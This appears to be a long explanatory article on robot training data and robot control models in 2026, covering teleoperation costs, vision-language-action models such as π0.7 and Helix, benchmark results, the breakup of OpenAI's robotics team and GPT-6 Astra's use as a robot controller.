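OpenAI has not disclosed how many hours it has recorded, but we can make a rough estimate by assuming that each of 100 operators works 1,920 hours a year (eight hours a day, five days a week, for 48 weeks). We also assume that half of the time an arm is in use produces recordings good enough to keep, and that resets, breaks, repairs and failed attempts take up the rest.

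The estimate depends heavily on how many people each arm needs. ResumeGeni's *Robot Teleoperator* (2026), a vacancy in San Francisco with a different employer, describes a job in which two people share each robot. One operates it while the other watches the video feeds and resets the scene, and they swap roles during the shift. OpenAI may or may not work this way. The estimate uses a wage of $35 an hour, from Weekday's *Robotics Data Collection & Annotation*, a vacancy for robot operators in nearby Santa Clara.

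| Estimate for 100 operators | One person per arm | Two people per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Paid hours a year | 192,000 | 192,000 |
| Arms they could keep running day and night | 22 | 11 |
| Usable hours a year | 96,000 | 48,000 |
| Wages per usable hour | $70 | $140 |

Wages would come to $6.7 million a year, before the cost of the arms, engineers, rent and the services partner's margin. GELLO's parts cost about as much as one operator earns in a day, so its low price matters less than how much more productive it makes each paid hour.

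Robot developers have reported totals both far below and far above this range. In February 2025, Figure said it had trained the first version of its Helix model on about 500 hours of teleoperation, which 100 operators could record in less than a week. In November 2025, the start-up Generalist said it had 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation data for its GEN-0 model and was adding 10,000 hours a week. OpenAI's San Francisco laboratory would need roughly three to six years to collect 270,000 hours. To match Generalist's weekly pace, OpenAI would need about 540 to 1,080 operators under the same assumptions. Richmond's mayor expects 730 jobs, which is within that range, but he did not say how many would go to data collectors.

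Hours are also a crude measure of training data. A policy may learn less from a thousand hours of data on one toaster in one room than from a hundred hours spread over a hundred kitchens, and a laboratory in an office building is better suited to collecting the first kind.

### Other ways to get the data

People filming themselves can supply varied data much faster. Memories.ai, a San Francisco start-up, pays gig workers to wear a small camera on the head, chest or wrist while they cook, stock shelves or repair equipment. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company recorded more than 1 million hours in the first month of its trial, at least 120 times the monthly estimate above for the San Francisco laboratory. It aims to reach 10 million hours by March 2027. Memories.ai has raised a total of $16 million, so unless its customers have paid much of the cost, an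 hour of footage costs at most $16 and probably far less. Its customers include three of the top five frontier AI laboratories, which it declined to name.

Other companies collect similar footage. Stephanie Yang of CNN describes people who film their chores with smartphones strapped to their heads. Business Insider's *Inside the glass-walled Tesla lab where workers train the Optimus robot* describes Tesla workers who wear five cameras and repeat actions such as wiping a table hundreds of times in an eight-hour shift.

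Such video contains no robot actions, the part of each record that imitation learning needs most. Developers have to infer how the person's hand moved, then work out how a robot with different fingers and joints could achieve the same result. Rick Zhuang of the chipmaker Nvidia, which works with Memories.ai, told Shao that recognising an activity is different from knowing exactly how a hand grips a tool, especially when objects partly hide the hand. The cameras also don't measure force, and they may film colleagues and passers-by who never agreed to it. Zhuang considers human video most useful alongside robot demonstrations and simulation. Physical Intelligence has tested it in combination with teleoperation. Its co-founder Sergey Levine described such video as a source of knowledge about what can happen in the world, which complements a robot's own data.

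Simulation is cheaper still per hour. OpenAI trained its Rubik's Cube policy for about 114 million simulated hours, but all of them involved one hand and one object. Bread, cloth and cables bend and catch in ways that simulators reproduce poorly, so engineers must put much work into each new task. OpenAI has not given up on simulation. It advertised for a *Simulation Realism Engineer* with experience of tuning simulated contact between objects and building digital twins, which are virtual copies of particular physical systems.

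Robots already at work provide the best data for reducing accumulating errors, because they record the situations their own policies lead them into. If a person steps in, the robot also records the correction. Each extra hour of data costs little once customers are paying for the machines, but the robots must first be useful enough for someone to buy and safe enough to leave running. Their data also cover only the jobs customers give them, and a robot in a home would film the people who live there. OpenAI has not announced a fleet of its own, so it cannot yet rely on this source.

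| Source of data | Cost | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | About $70 to $140 in wages per usable hour, on the estimate above | Exact robot actions for a chosen task | Needs a person for every hour |
| Simulation | Computing time, plus engineers' work on each scene | Practice at scale, including failures | Sim-to-real gap, above all in contact |
| Video of people | Probably well under $16 an hour | Variety of homes, tools and methods | No robot actions or forces |
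| Deployed robots | Low per hour, after the cost of a working fleet | The policy's own mistakes and people's corrections | Requires a useful robot first |

Teleoperation is the most expensive of these methods per hour for a company without a fleet, but it is hard to replace. A policy can learn thousands of ways to make toast from video and practise in simulation, but developers still need some recordings from the real robot to teach the policy to turn that knowledge into motor commands. It is unclear how many recordings they need, so 100 operators could be too few or more than enough.

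### What OpenAI measures

OpenAI's advertisement for an *Operations Program Manager* lists the laboratory's main measurements as utilisation, cycle time, throughput, downtime, operator productivity and data quality. All but data quality are factory measures. Cycle time is the time from the start of one recording to the start of the next, and utilisation is the share of the available time in which a station is working. The manager would use time studies to find bottlenecks, help to maintain written work instructions, and keep stations ready for each "campaign" of recording. OpenAI asked for three to five years' experience in fields such as manufacturing or robotics and offered $177,000 to $251,000 a year plus shares.

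The person hired through the Built In advertisement would plan on a larger scale, forecasting capacity from the number of stations and operators and the time the equipment is working, and preparing stations at several sites. The software engineer would design control interfaces for robots of various shapes and help automate the testing of policies. The advertisements describe an operation that OpenAI intended to expand and to use for more than one type of arm.

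They contain no results, however. OpenAI does not give the number of stations, the hours recorded or the share of recordings it rejects. Nor does it explain what it means by data quality, the measure that matters most for training. A laboratory could increase its throughput by recording the same easy task all day and still produce a policy that fails in an unfamiliar kitchen. Judging the programme would require the success rate on new objects and in new rooms, and the intervention rate (how often a person has to step in per task or per hour).

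The job advertisements may also be out of date, because OpenAI has since reorganised its robotics work. In early December 2026, about three weeks after Shao reported the end of the stand-alone robotics team, OpenAI's careers page listed 17 robotics vacancies, most of them for hardware. None had robotics data acquisition in its title, so OpenAI may have filled or dropped the data acquisition posts it had advertised earlier. It was still looking for a robotics software engineer, whose duties include helping to "develop and grow our data collection labs".

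## How models built for robots turn sight into movement

Developers increasingly use such recordings to train vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. OpenAI has not published one. The start-up Physical Intelligence, which lists OpenAI among its backers, has described its models in unusual detail, so this section follows its April 2026 model, π0.7, through a single task.

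### Putting bread in a toaster

Suppose a two-armed robot at a kitchen counter has to put a slice of bread in the toaster. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that receives images from up to four cameras: one at the front, one on each wrist and sometimes one at the back. The model also receives the angles of the robot's joints and up to six earlier frames from each camera, taken one second apart.

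The text instruction, or prompt, gives the whole task ("put the bread in the toaster"), the next small step ("pick up the bread") and labels for speed and quality. Annotators at Physical Intelligence score the quality of recorded attempts from 1 to 5 and mark the parts that contain a mistake, and the model trains with these labels in its prompt. When the robot is working, the prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes.

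The labels let the company train on clumsy and failed attempts without the policy learning to copy them. To test this, Ai and colleagues trained models on the best 30, 50 and 80 percent of laundry-folding recordings and on the full set, using one model with labels and one without for each set. The model with labels kept improving as poorer recordings were added, while the one without could get worse. If OpenAI's laboratory throws away its failed attempts, it may be wasting useful data.

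Inside π0.7, a vision encoder converts the images into tokens, which are lists of numbers, and the words become tokens too. A network of 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which Google had already trained on images and text, then passes information between the tokens, layer by layer. By the end, the tokens for the word "toaster" also carry information from the part of the image that shows the toaster's slot. The model's internal representation of the task consists of these lists, with no readable entry such as "slot, 31 centimetres ahead", so engineers cannot simply look up what went wrong when the robot misses.

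A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the action expert, takes this representation and outputs 50 successive sets of joint targets. Most of Physical Intelligence's robots run at 50 steps a second, so this is one second of movement. A simple motor controller then turns each target into a force. For every joint it computes

torque = K_p (q* − q) − K_d v

where q* is the target angle, q the measured angle and v the joint's speed. Engineers choose the constants K_p and K_d. The first term pulls the joint towards its target and the second damps the movement so that it doesn't overshoot. If the bread catches on the rim of the slot, the arm stops while its target moves on, the difference grows and the motor pushes harder. Nothing in the formula concerns bread, so the correction has to come from the model, as new targets based on new images.

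### Why the model predicts many actions at once

On an Nvidia H100, a powerful data-centre processor, π0.7 takes 38 milliseconds to compute its output in its most basic form and up to 127 with all its inputs. Each step of movement lasts 20 milliseconds. The model therefore predicts 50 steps at a time, because the arm would keep stopping if it had to wait for each one. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of these steps and computes the next group, called a chunk, while it moves. Ai and colleagues train the model with simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds so that each new chunk continues smoothly from the movement already under way.

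Chunks also help with a weakness of imitation learning. If operators have passed an obstacle on different sides, a policy that chose again every 20 milliseconds could waver between left and right, but a chunk commits it to one side for a while. The policy also has fewer choices to get wrong, since a 30-second attempt at the toaster has 1,500 steps at this speed but only 60 chunks of 25 steps.

The drawback is that the robot reacts more slowly. If somebody moves the toaster just after the cameras take their images, the arm may keep moving toward the old position for half a second or more.

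### Tokens and continuous movements

A developer can get a language model to produce movements by treating them as text. The developer divides each joint's range into, say, 256 intervals and gives each interval its own token. The model is then trained to output these tokens one after another, just as it is trained to output words.

But rounding loses precision. If a joint turns through 180 degrees, each of the 256 intervals covers 0.7 degrees, which is nearly 9 millimetres at the end of a 70-centimetre arm. The method is also slow because the model has to produce the numbers one after another, and two six-jointed arms with grippers need 14 per step, or 700 for a 50-step chunk. Physical Intelligence's FAST method compresses a chunk into far fewer tokens, and the company says it can use FAST to train general-purpose policies five times faster than it trained its earlier models.

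Flow matching produces the whole chunk together, as continuous numbers. In training, the program takes a recorded chunk *a* and an equally long list of random numbers ε, and mixes them in a random proportion *t* between 0 and 1:

x = (1 − t) ε + t a

The network receives this mixture with the images and the instruction, and learns to output a − ε, the direction from the noise to the real movement. To produce a new movement, it starts from fresh noise and follows its predicted direction in a few short steps (five for π0.7). Diffusion, a closely related method used in many image generators, learns to remove noise gradually and usually needs more steps.

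Each chunk of actions starts from different noise, so in the same scene the model can generate a path to the left of the obstacle one time and to the right another time, instead of an average of the two.

π0.7 uses both methods. Ai and colleagues train the large network to predict FAST tokens, which is the more stable kind of training, and the action expert to produce continuous movements by flow matching. They also prevent the action expert's training from altering the large network, which might otherwise lose some of what it learned from images and text. Once the robot is running, only the action expert's output moves the arms.

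### Slow reasoning and fast control

A model large enough to interpret instructions in an unfamiliar kitchen is too slow to control a robot smoothly, and faster models are usually too small to generalise well. Figure's *Helix*, announced in February 2025, describes a system that splits the work between two networks. The larger one, which Figure calls System 2, has 7 billion parameters. Seven to nine times a second, it processes the images and the instruction and summarises them in a latent vector, a list of numbers with no fixed meaning in words. System 1, with 80 million parameters, combines the newest vector with fresh images and outputs targets for the robot's upper body, including individual fingers, 200 times a second. Each vector is therefore used for about 25 consecutive outputs.

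Figure trained the two networks together on roughly 500 hours of teleoperated demonstrations. To label the demonstrations, it gave video clips to another model, which wrote an instruction for each clip that could have led to the action shown. During training, Figure also fed System 2 slightly older inputs than System 1, because the vector is always a little out of date on a working robot.

System 1 outputs continuous numbers and learns by ordinary regression rather than diffusion or flow matching. Figure presents this simplicity as an advantage over tokens. Regression pulls predictions towards the average of the demonstrations, so System 1 should in principle struggle when some demonstrations go left and others go right. Consistent operators and a detailed enough vector could limit this problem.

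Figure reported that its robots picked up thousands of household objects on request, none of which had been used in training. But it gave no success rate, and Mossalgue points out that the technical details come from the company and have not been independently reproduced.

Google DeepMind divides the work differently. The company's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) describes the slow part of its system, which builds on the general-purpose model Gemini 3.5 Flash. This part plans the steps, sends them as text to a separate vision-language-action model and checks the progress. People can read the text, and engineers can replace the planner without retraining the rest, but a few words cannot specify exactly where to grip a slice of bread. A vector can carry that detail, but people cannot read it directly.

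### Why a standing robot cannot wait

A half-second delay makes an arm bolted to a table move clumsily, but it may cause a two-legged robot to fall over.

A simple model of a standing robot is an inverted pendulum, a weight balanced on top of a rod that pivots at the floor. Gravity accelerates the lean in proportion to its size. For a small angle θ and a rod of length L,

θ″ = (g / L) θ

where θ″ is the angular acceleration and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. The lean then grows in proportion to e^(t/T), where T = √(L/g) is the time constant. With L = 1 metre, roughly the height of a person-sized robot's centre of mass, T is about 0.32 seconds.

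When a body is already toppling at its natural rate, an uncorrected lean therefore grows about 23-fold in one second, so 1 degree becomes 23. A body that starts at rest has to pick up speed, so its lean grows about 11-fold in the first second, which still leaves little time to correct it.

| Time without a correction | Where such an interval occurs | Size of the lean afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | Helix 02's balance network | 1.003 times as large |
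| 5 milliseconds | Helix's System 1 | 1.02 times |
| 125 milliseconds | Helix's System 2 | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 seconds | A 25-step chunk from π0.7 | 4.8 times |
| 1 second | All 50 steps of the chunk | 23 times |

A real robot can also bend at the hips or take a step to keep its balance, but it has to start early because its feet and motors can exert only so much force. π0.7 can use half-second chunks of movement because its robots have fixed or wheeled bases. If OpenAI's humanoid has legs, it will need a fast balance controller on board, no matter how capable the model that interprets its instructions is.

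The first Helix controlled only the upper body. In January 2026 Figure added a third layer, System 0, which handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, this network has just 10 million parameters and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Figure trained it in simulation to follow more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement. It ran over 200,000 simulations at once and randomly varied their physics, much as OpenAI had done to train its robot hand. Simulation works better for balance than for handling toast, because a stiff body on a hard floor is much easier to simulate.

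To show the three layers working together, Figure filmed a robot for four minutes as it unloaded a dishwasher, put the dishes away in cabinets across the kitchen, then reloaded the dishwasher and started it. The robot performed 61 actions without human help, closing a drawer with its hip and lifting the dishwasher door with its foot when its hands were full. A robot that could not correct any mistakes would need to succeed at 98.9 percent of its actions to have a 50 percent chance of completing all 61. Figure says its robot recovers from some errors, which lowers that requirement, but does not say how many attempts the film took.

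### Predicting the scene with a world model

A vision-language-action model outputs movements without necessarily predicting their results, whereas a world model predicts how the scene will change, including in response to actions. Video generators are a natural starting point for world models, because a program must learn something about how bread falls to produce a realistic video of it dropping into a toaster. OpenAI took this approach at the start of 2026, when its researchers expected to build on Sora, its video generator. Shao reports that the company has since dropped Sora to free computing resources for its core products.

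Developers can use a world model to plan a robot's movements. A program proposes several sequences of actions, the world model predicts the video each would produce, and the robot carries out the sequence predicted to end closest to the goal. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, a 2026 review of the field, lists Cosmos Policy, a project that adapts video models for both control and planning.

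π0.7 uses a cheaper kind of prediction. Its world model, an adapted image generator of 14 billion parameters, receives the current camera images and the next small step. It then generates pictures of the scene as it should look when that step is done, perhaps with the bread halfway into the slot. The policy has only to work out the movements that lead from the present images to those pictures, which is an easier problem than starting from words.

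The pictures helped most when an instruction went against the training data. Physical Intelligence's recordings included robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave, but none moving it back. When Ai and colleagues asked for the reverse, generated pictures were critical to success. The model had a strong tendency to repeat the movement in its training data, and a picture of the food back in the fridge specified the goal more directly than words alone.

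Generating a set of pictures takes 1.25 seconds on four H100 processors. The robot keeps moving during that time, and the system generates a new set only when the step changes or four seconds have passed. Comparing eight possible plans one after another, at 1.25 seconds each, would take ten seconds. These delays support Zaremba's worry in 2021 that video models might be too large to control a robot in real time, though such models can still guide a faster policy.

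World models can also produce training data. A developer gives one a photograph of a kitchen and an instruction, and it generates a video of a robot doing the task. A second network, trained on real recordings, then estimates which joint movements would lead from each frame to the next. The result has the same form as a teleoperated demonstration, but no operator has to record it. However, a policy trained on this data can learn from errors in the video. If the generated bread passes through the toaster's wall, the policy learns a movement that will fail with a real toaster.

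Nvidia is developing this approach on a large scale. TMTPost reports that the company presented Cosmos 3 in Berlin in October 2026 as the first model to combine synthetic world generation, visual reasoning and action.

### What the models achieved in 2026

Fox's *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (2026) describes Helix 2.5, a new version of Helix that Figure released in September and tested in 30 homes the robot had never entered. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) gives results for a smaller model that runs on the robot itself. The table lists both sets of results alongside those from Physical Intelligence's hardest comparison with people. The developers ran all of these tests themselves.

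| Model and task | What was new | Success rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.7: folding a shirt with two industrial arms | This task on this robot | 80% | 80.6% for expert human operators |
| Helix 2.5: tidying living rooms, making beds, folding towels | The homes, furniture and objects | 56% | 8% without pretraining on human activity |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2: tasks on a Dexmate robot | The robot, until a short extra training | 75.6% | 33.3% for the previous version |
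| The same model: tasks on a low-cost SO101 robot | The robot, until a short extra training | 53.3% | 6.7% for the previous version |

The shirt test is the only one with a human baseline. Physical Intelligence had no recordings of these large, heavy arms folding laundry, and π0.7 had learned the task from smaller robots. The ten human operators were in the top 2 percent of the company's staff by experience, with an average of 375 hours. They had never folded a shirt with these arms and got no practice. Each made three attempts, starting with the shirt flat on the table.

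π0.7 therefore matched skilled people controlling an unfamiliar machine, which is much easier than matching a person who folds with their own hands. Thirty attempts are also few. A success rate of about 80 percent could reflect a true rate anywhere from 63 to 90. (Thirty pass-or-fail attempts cannot give exactly 80.6 percent, so the published count or the scoring must differ slightly from this description.) The figures of about 86 and 91 percent that TMTPost gave as success rates come from the same test, but they measure how far through the task the robot got on average.

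Ai and colleagues also tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, using 14 sequences of three to six instructions. It followed far more of the instructions than the company's earlier models did. Its success rate often exceeds 90 percent on tasks it has practised and falls to between 60 and 80 percent on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

One of the new tasks was toasting a bagel. No robot recording in the training data showed it, although similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in outside datasets. π0.7 could not do unfamiliar jobs this long, some of which take up to five minutes, when given only the overall goal, but it could when a person talked it through each step. The researchers then used those spoken instructions to train a planner to prompt the robot instead. The planner did roughly as well as the human coach, without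 any new teleoperation. If OpenAI can do the same, it could teach its robot some household jobs with far fewer operators.

The company's trials in working businesses are less well documented. In February 2026 it reported that an earlier model, π0.6, had run a laundry robot at a cleaning firm, in a project with the company's partner Weave Robotics. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) says the robot worked autonomously 92 percent of the time. The other 8 percent is nearly five minutes an hour, so somebody has to stay available. The same model packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse.

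Figure tested Helix 2.5 in the widest range of new surroundings. It counted an attempt as a success only if the robot finished the whole task, and it collected no data in the 30 homes. Figure had rented the homes around San Francisco, according to *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. With a 56 percent success rate, a robot given three such chores would finish all three less than a fifth of the time, if each attempt were independent. Neither Fox nor 凤凰网 says how many attempts Figure made.

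The rise from 8 to 56 percent shows how much the model gained from first training on Index, Figure's collection of recordings of human activity. Figure kept the architecture, task recordings and testing the same in both cases. The Index recordings contain no robot actions. Figure's *Introducing Index* says the company first tried to buy data, but no supplier could meet its needs for volume, variety and quality. Fox reports that more than 90,000 people now contribute each week, adding about 35 minutes of recordings every second, or some 50,000 hours a day. By the previous section's estimate, OpenAI's 100 operators would need six months to a year to record that much, though their recordings would include exact robot movements.

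Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says the on-device version of Google DeepMind's model typically needs fewer than 200 examples and a few hours to adapt to a new body. Google DeepMind does not give the number of trials, but each percentage it reports corresponds to a whole number out of 45, so there may have been 45 trials for each. It warns that the model still has limited ability to generalise to unfamiliar tasks and to control robots with many joints.

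The larger Gemini Robotics 2 can control a whole humanoid. Parada describes the Apollo 2 robot walking to a table, picking up a watering can and placing it in a bin on a low shelf. She admits that the robots need to move faster. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the same trained parameters worked with two kinds of robotic hand and with a pair of arms with grippers.

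Robots' hands are still their weak point. Parada's announcement gives sealing a ziplock bag as an example of the delicate work a five-fingered hand can now do. In Google DeepMind's own tests, the hand succeeded 40 percent of the time, according to eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*, while a two-fingered gripper completed a precise insertion task 89.6 percent of the time. The tasks differ, so the fingers alone don't explain the gap. OpenAI could film a humanoid sealing a bag in 2027 even if the robot failed most of the time.

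Nvidia is hard to rank against the others because it mainly supplies models that robot makers adapt themselves. In July 2026 it introduced one such model, GR00T 1.7, as part of a toolkit for developing humanoid control policies. The model's success rate will depend heavily on the robot and the training examples each customer adds.

Comparisons between developers will stay rough while each chooses its own tasks, rooms and definition of success. Researchers are building shared tests, and *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey from November, cites several. RoboArena spreads real-world trials across different sites, and LIBERO-PRO is meant to expose models that have memorised a benchmark. Even these tests can't fully establish which tasks are new to a model. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their training data are so large that they can't be sure which tasks π0.7 was never trained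 on in some form.

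## General-purpose models as robot controllers and the end of OpenAI's robotics team

The models described so far all learned from recordings of robots. In September 2026 researchers began connecting robots to GPT-6 Astra and found that it could often control them without further training. Two months later OpenAI gave this as its reason for dissolving its second robotics team.

### The second team, 2024 to 2026

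OpenAI rebuilt its robotics team in 2024 and 2025. According to Altman, as reported by The Decoder, the team grew out of a world-simulation research programme led by Aditya Ramesh. The same programme took in the Sora team after OpenAI closed its video app. That origin helps explain why the researchers first expected to control robots with video models.

OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics left in 2026, according to gentic.news' *OpenAI's robotics ambitions hit roadblock as hardware chief departs*. *OpenAI re-enters robotics with humanoid robot ambitions* (2026), from the news aggregator NBot, names the executive as Kalinowski and attributes the resignation to work for the Pentagon. Neither account suggests a dispute about robots.

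Altman publicly announced OpenAI Robotics around the beginning of June and advertised 19 jobs, according to 宋思杭's *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (2026) on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The article says the team lasted 166 days, but that count starts with Altman's announcement, when the team was already more than a year old. OpenAI was still recruiting heavily in September, with base salaries of up to $500,000, according to 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026).

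On 13 November Shao reported in Fortune that the team no longer existed, and OpenAI confirmed it. The robotics researchers joined the main research organisation under Mark Chen, the chief research officer. The applied robotics and hardware staff moved to the Applied organisation under Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The change was so recent that OpenAI still had a booth that week at the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin, Texas, but Fortune found it empty, without a logo.

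A spokesperson told Fortune that robotics remained a core part of OpenAI's long-term vision and that it was still committed to bringing general-purpose robots into the world. OpenAI engineer David Schnurr wrote on X that robotics research was continuing and that 15 robotics jobs were open. 智东西's *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队* (2026) points out that OpenAI had more than 800 vacancies in all, so robotics accounted for less than 2 percent.

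Fortune and several Chinese outlets repeated Altman's earlier target of 2027 after the reorganisation, but the spokesperson reportedly mentioned neither a year nor a humanoid. OpenAI has not withdrawn the plan, and Fortune describes the robot as still in development, but Altman has not publicly renewed the date since he split up the people who were to meet it.

### How Astra came to control robots

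OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model state of the art in computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, but did not list robotics. OpenAI also showed three-dimensional models that Astra had made, including a car transmission. Williams (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that Astra's jump in spatial reasoning led people to try it on robots.

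In the best-known early test, OpenAI robotics employee Thijs Simonian gave Astra a robot arm, some paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The arm was an SO-101, which costs about $150, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). Astra painted the bridge five times, using camera images to improve on each attempt, and the last painting was very good. Painting suits a slow model because the paper stays still while the model computes its next stroke, and a crooked line does no damage.

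Nvidia's study *Astranomy*, the source of the figures that Fortune cited, tested Astra on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks for a robot arm. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* that Astra succeeded 74.8 percent of the time, compared with 51.0 percent for the best specialised robot model on the same leaderboard. Astra achieved this score while running inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where it could write programs and use tools. When it only output movements, it scored 66.3 percent, which still beat the specialised model.

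宋 adds that OpenAI had intended to distill its internal video model, that is, to train a smaller, faster model to imitate it, but skipped this step. If Astra could already control an arm, the company had less reason to do that work.

### Connecting a general-purpose model to a robot

Astra outputs text, while a motor needs an electrical current. Developers can divide the work between them in several ways.

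The oldest approach is to let the model choose from skills the robot already has. In 2022, Google's SayCan system used a language model to break the job of cleaning up a spill into steps such as fetching a rag, and other software moved the robot. The robot could do nothing outside its list of skills. This limit still matters with a much better model. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested Astra on a physical two-armed robot. When Astra had to pick preset movements from written descriptions, it succeeded only 25 percent of the time on the easier of two tests.

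Astra does far better at this job if the skill is a learned policy that accepts free-form instructions. Le Fil Robotique's *Astra peut-il résoudre RoboMME sans exploser le budget ?* (2026) describes a system for simulated tasks that need memory, such as finding an object that has since been hidden. Astra chooses the next small goal, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model produces the movements, and a small third model checks whether the goal has been reached. The system completed 79.1 percent of episodes, 34.6 percentage points more than the best published system that received no privileged information. It called Astra fewer than four times in an average episode of 81 seconds.

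Astra can also write the robot's control program. 量子位's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026) describes Nvidia's ASPIRE framework, which records what the cameras recognised, the grip the program chose, the arm's path and any collision. After a failure, the model searches this record for the cause, edits the code and runs the robot again. It saves whatever works in a library for later tasks. Jim Fan, Nvidia's head of robotics, said his team connected Astra to ASPIRE on the day of its release. Overnight it reached 99 percent on the 80 simulated tasks of LIBERO-Pro, the test for memorisation.

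Once Astra has written a program, the program runs without it, as fast as the robot's computer allows. Astra sometimes writes such programs unprompted. In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026), researchers had it press lift buttons with a low-cost mobile robot, and it wrote a short program to guide the finger by camera. In simulation, versions that the researchers tidied up cut the time for that part of the task by 29 to 31 percent. Code is less promising for handling a crumpled towel, because the towel's possible shapes are hard to list in advance.

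In the most direct arrangement, the model outputs target positions. To put bread in a toaster, Astra would receive the camera images and reply with coordinates and an angle for the gripper. Standard software would then calculate the joint angles needed, and motor controllers would move the joints to those angles. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a study covering 12 benchmarks and eight physical robot set-ups, found that Astra did better with gripper positions than with joint angles. That makes sense for a model trained on language and images, since a position in front of the toaster is easier to relate to a picture than the angle of a robot's elbow.

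Alternatively, a specialised policy can propose each movement for Astra to accept or correct. The Chinese robot company Galbot compared these last two methods in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). In its main test of this kind, π0.5 proposed 50 steps of movement, and Astra either let the robot carry out the first few or replaced them with up to five steps of its own.

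| Galbot's simulated tests | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Astra correcting π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab: ten tasks, mostly picking up and placing objects with one arm (success rate) | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| RoboDojo: ten harder tasks, mostly for two arms (success rate) | 16%, from published results | 26% | 48% |
| Ten tasks with five-fingered hands (average score out of 100) | 44.2 | 16.6 | 61.6 |
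| One of those ten: putting bread in a slot (score out of 100) | 10 | 8 | 28 |

Each success rate for Astra comes from 50 attempts, and the bread score comes from only five. Astra was excellent at tasks where the hard part was working out which object to move and where, but poor at those that depended on how the fingers touched an object. Closing all the fingers at once sometimes pushed the object away, and in one trial Astra reported that an egg was upright when it was lying on its side.

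Supervision helped most on tasks with difficult contact. In the RoboDojo trials, 86 percent of the movement still came from π0.5, so Astra raised the success rate by changing a small part of what the robot did. On RoboLab, supervision slightly reduced the score, because π0.5 had no training on those tasks and its proposals were often not worth correcting. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Galbot's 98 percent came from ten RoboLab tasks, while Nvidia's 66.3 percent for direct control came from all 120.

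Finally, developers can train a general-purpose model further so that it outputs robot actions directly. Google did this in 2023 with RT-2, adding 130,000 robot demonstrations to the training of an existing model. The largest version had 55 billion parameters, ran on four chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second. Later vision-language-action models were smaller and faster. OpenAI has not said whether it will train a successor to Astra this way, but its recordings of teleoperated arms would be suitable training data.

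| Connection | Speed | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing skills | The skill runs at full speed, and the model is needed only between steps | That of the skill |
| Writing code | Full speed once the program works | That of the cameras and motion-planning software |
| Giving target positions | A pause of seconds or longer before each short movement | Good for placing objects, poor for tight fits and finger contact |
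| Correcting a policy | A pause at each review | Better than either model alone on most of Galbot's contact tasks |
| Further training on actions | One to three commands a second for the largest RT-2, 50 steps a second for π0.7 | Depends on the recordings |

### Results on physical robots

Astra had similar strengths and weaknesses outside simulation. 机器之心 reports that in one early test, Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Fitting the puzzle piece takes more precision, since a block can be a few centimetres off and still land in the bowl.

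In Toropov's experiment, Astra succeeded 90 percent of the time in a test of selecting objects when it controlled the two-armed robot directly, compared with 30 percent for conventional robot software. In an easier test on the same robot, Astra had succeeded 25 percent of the time when choosing from preset movements. The way developers connect a model to a robot can therefore matter as much as the model itself.

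The lift-button study included 12 trials on the physical robot. Giving Astra its notes from simulation roughly halved the average time it needed, as did giving it the robot's simulation files, which describe the shape of the robot's body. This transfer differs from the kind OpenAI's first team worked on because Astra can read its notes, look at the real button and adjust. The team's Rubik's Cube policy had to cope with every difference between the simulator and the real hand.

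*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* tested the model on arms with grippers, five-fingered hands, a wheeled robot and a humanoid. On the humanoid, Astra decided what to do while a separate, fast controller handled leg movement and balance. Astra did well at grasping objects on a table and moved its camera to get a better view, but it still struggled with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks.

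The researchers also found that success in simulation depended heavily on extra time. When they allowed ten times the usual number of steps on RoboDojo, Astra's success rate roughly tripled, to 81.9 percent, because it could detect a failed action and try again. A physical robot has fewer chances to retry, because it may already have dropped an egg, pressed too hard or reached the limit of a joint. Astra had also studied successful demonstrations of most of the simulated tasks beforehand. Such demonstrations are expensive to record on real robots, but OpenAI has an advantage because it already employs or contracts people to record them.

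### Seconds per decision and dollars per task

Astra is far too slow to balance a robot. Galbot tried it on a simulated obstacle course, where 30 seconds of walking took 250 calls to the model, averaging 40 seconds each, or about two and three-quarter hours in total. The simulator paused during every call, but a real robot would have fallen during the first one. Even with the pauses, none of the five attempts reached the goal. 机器之心 reports that another attempt to have Astra control a four-legged robot's walk, at 50 commands a second, lasted five seconds.

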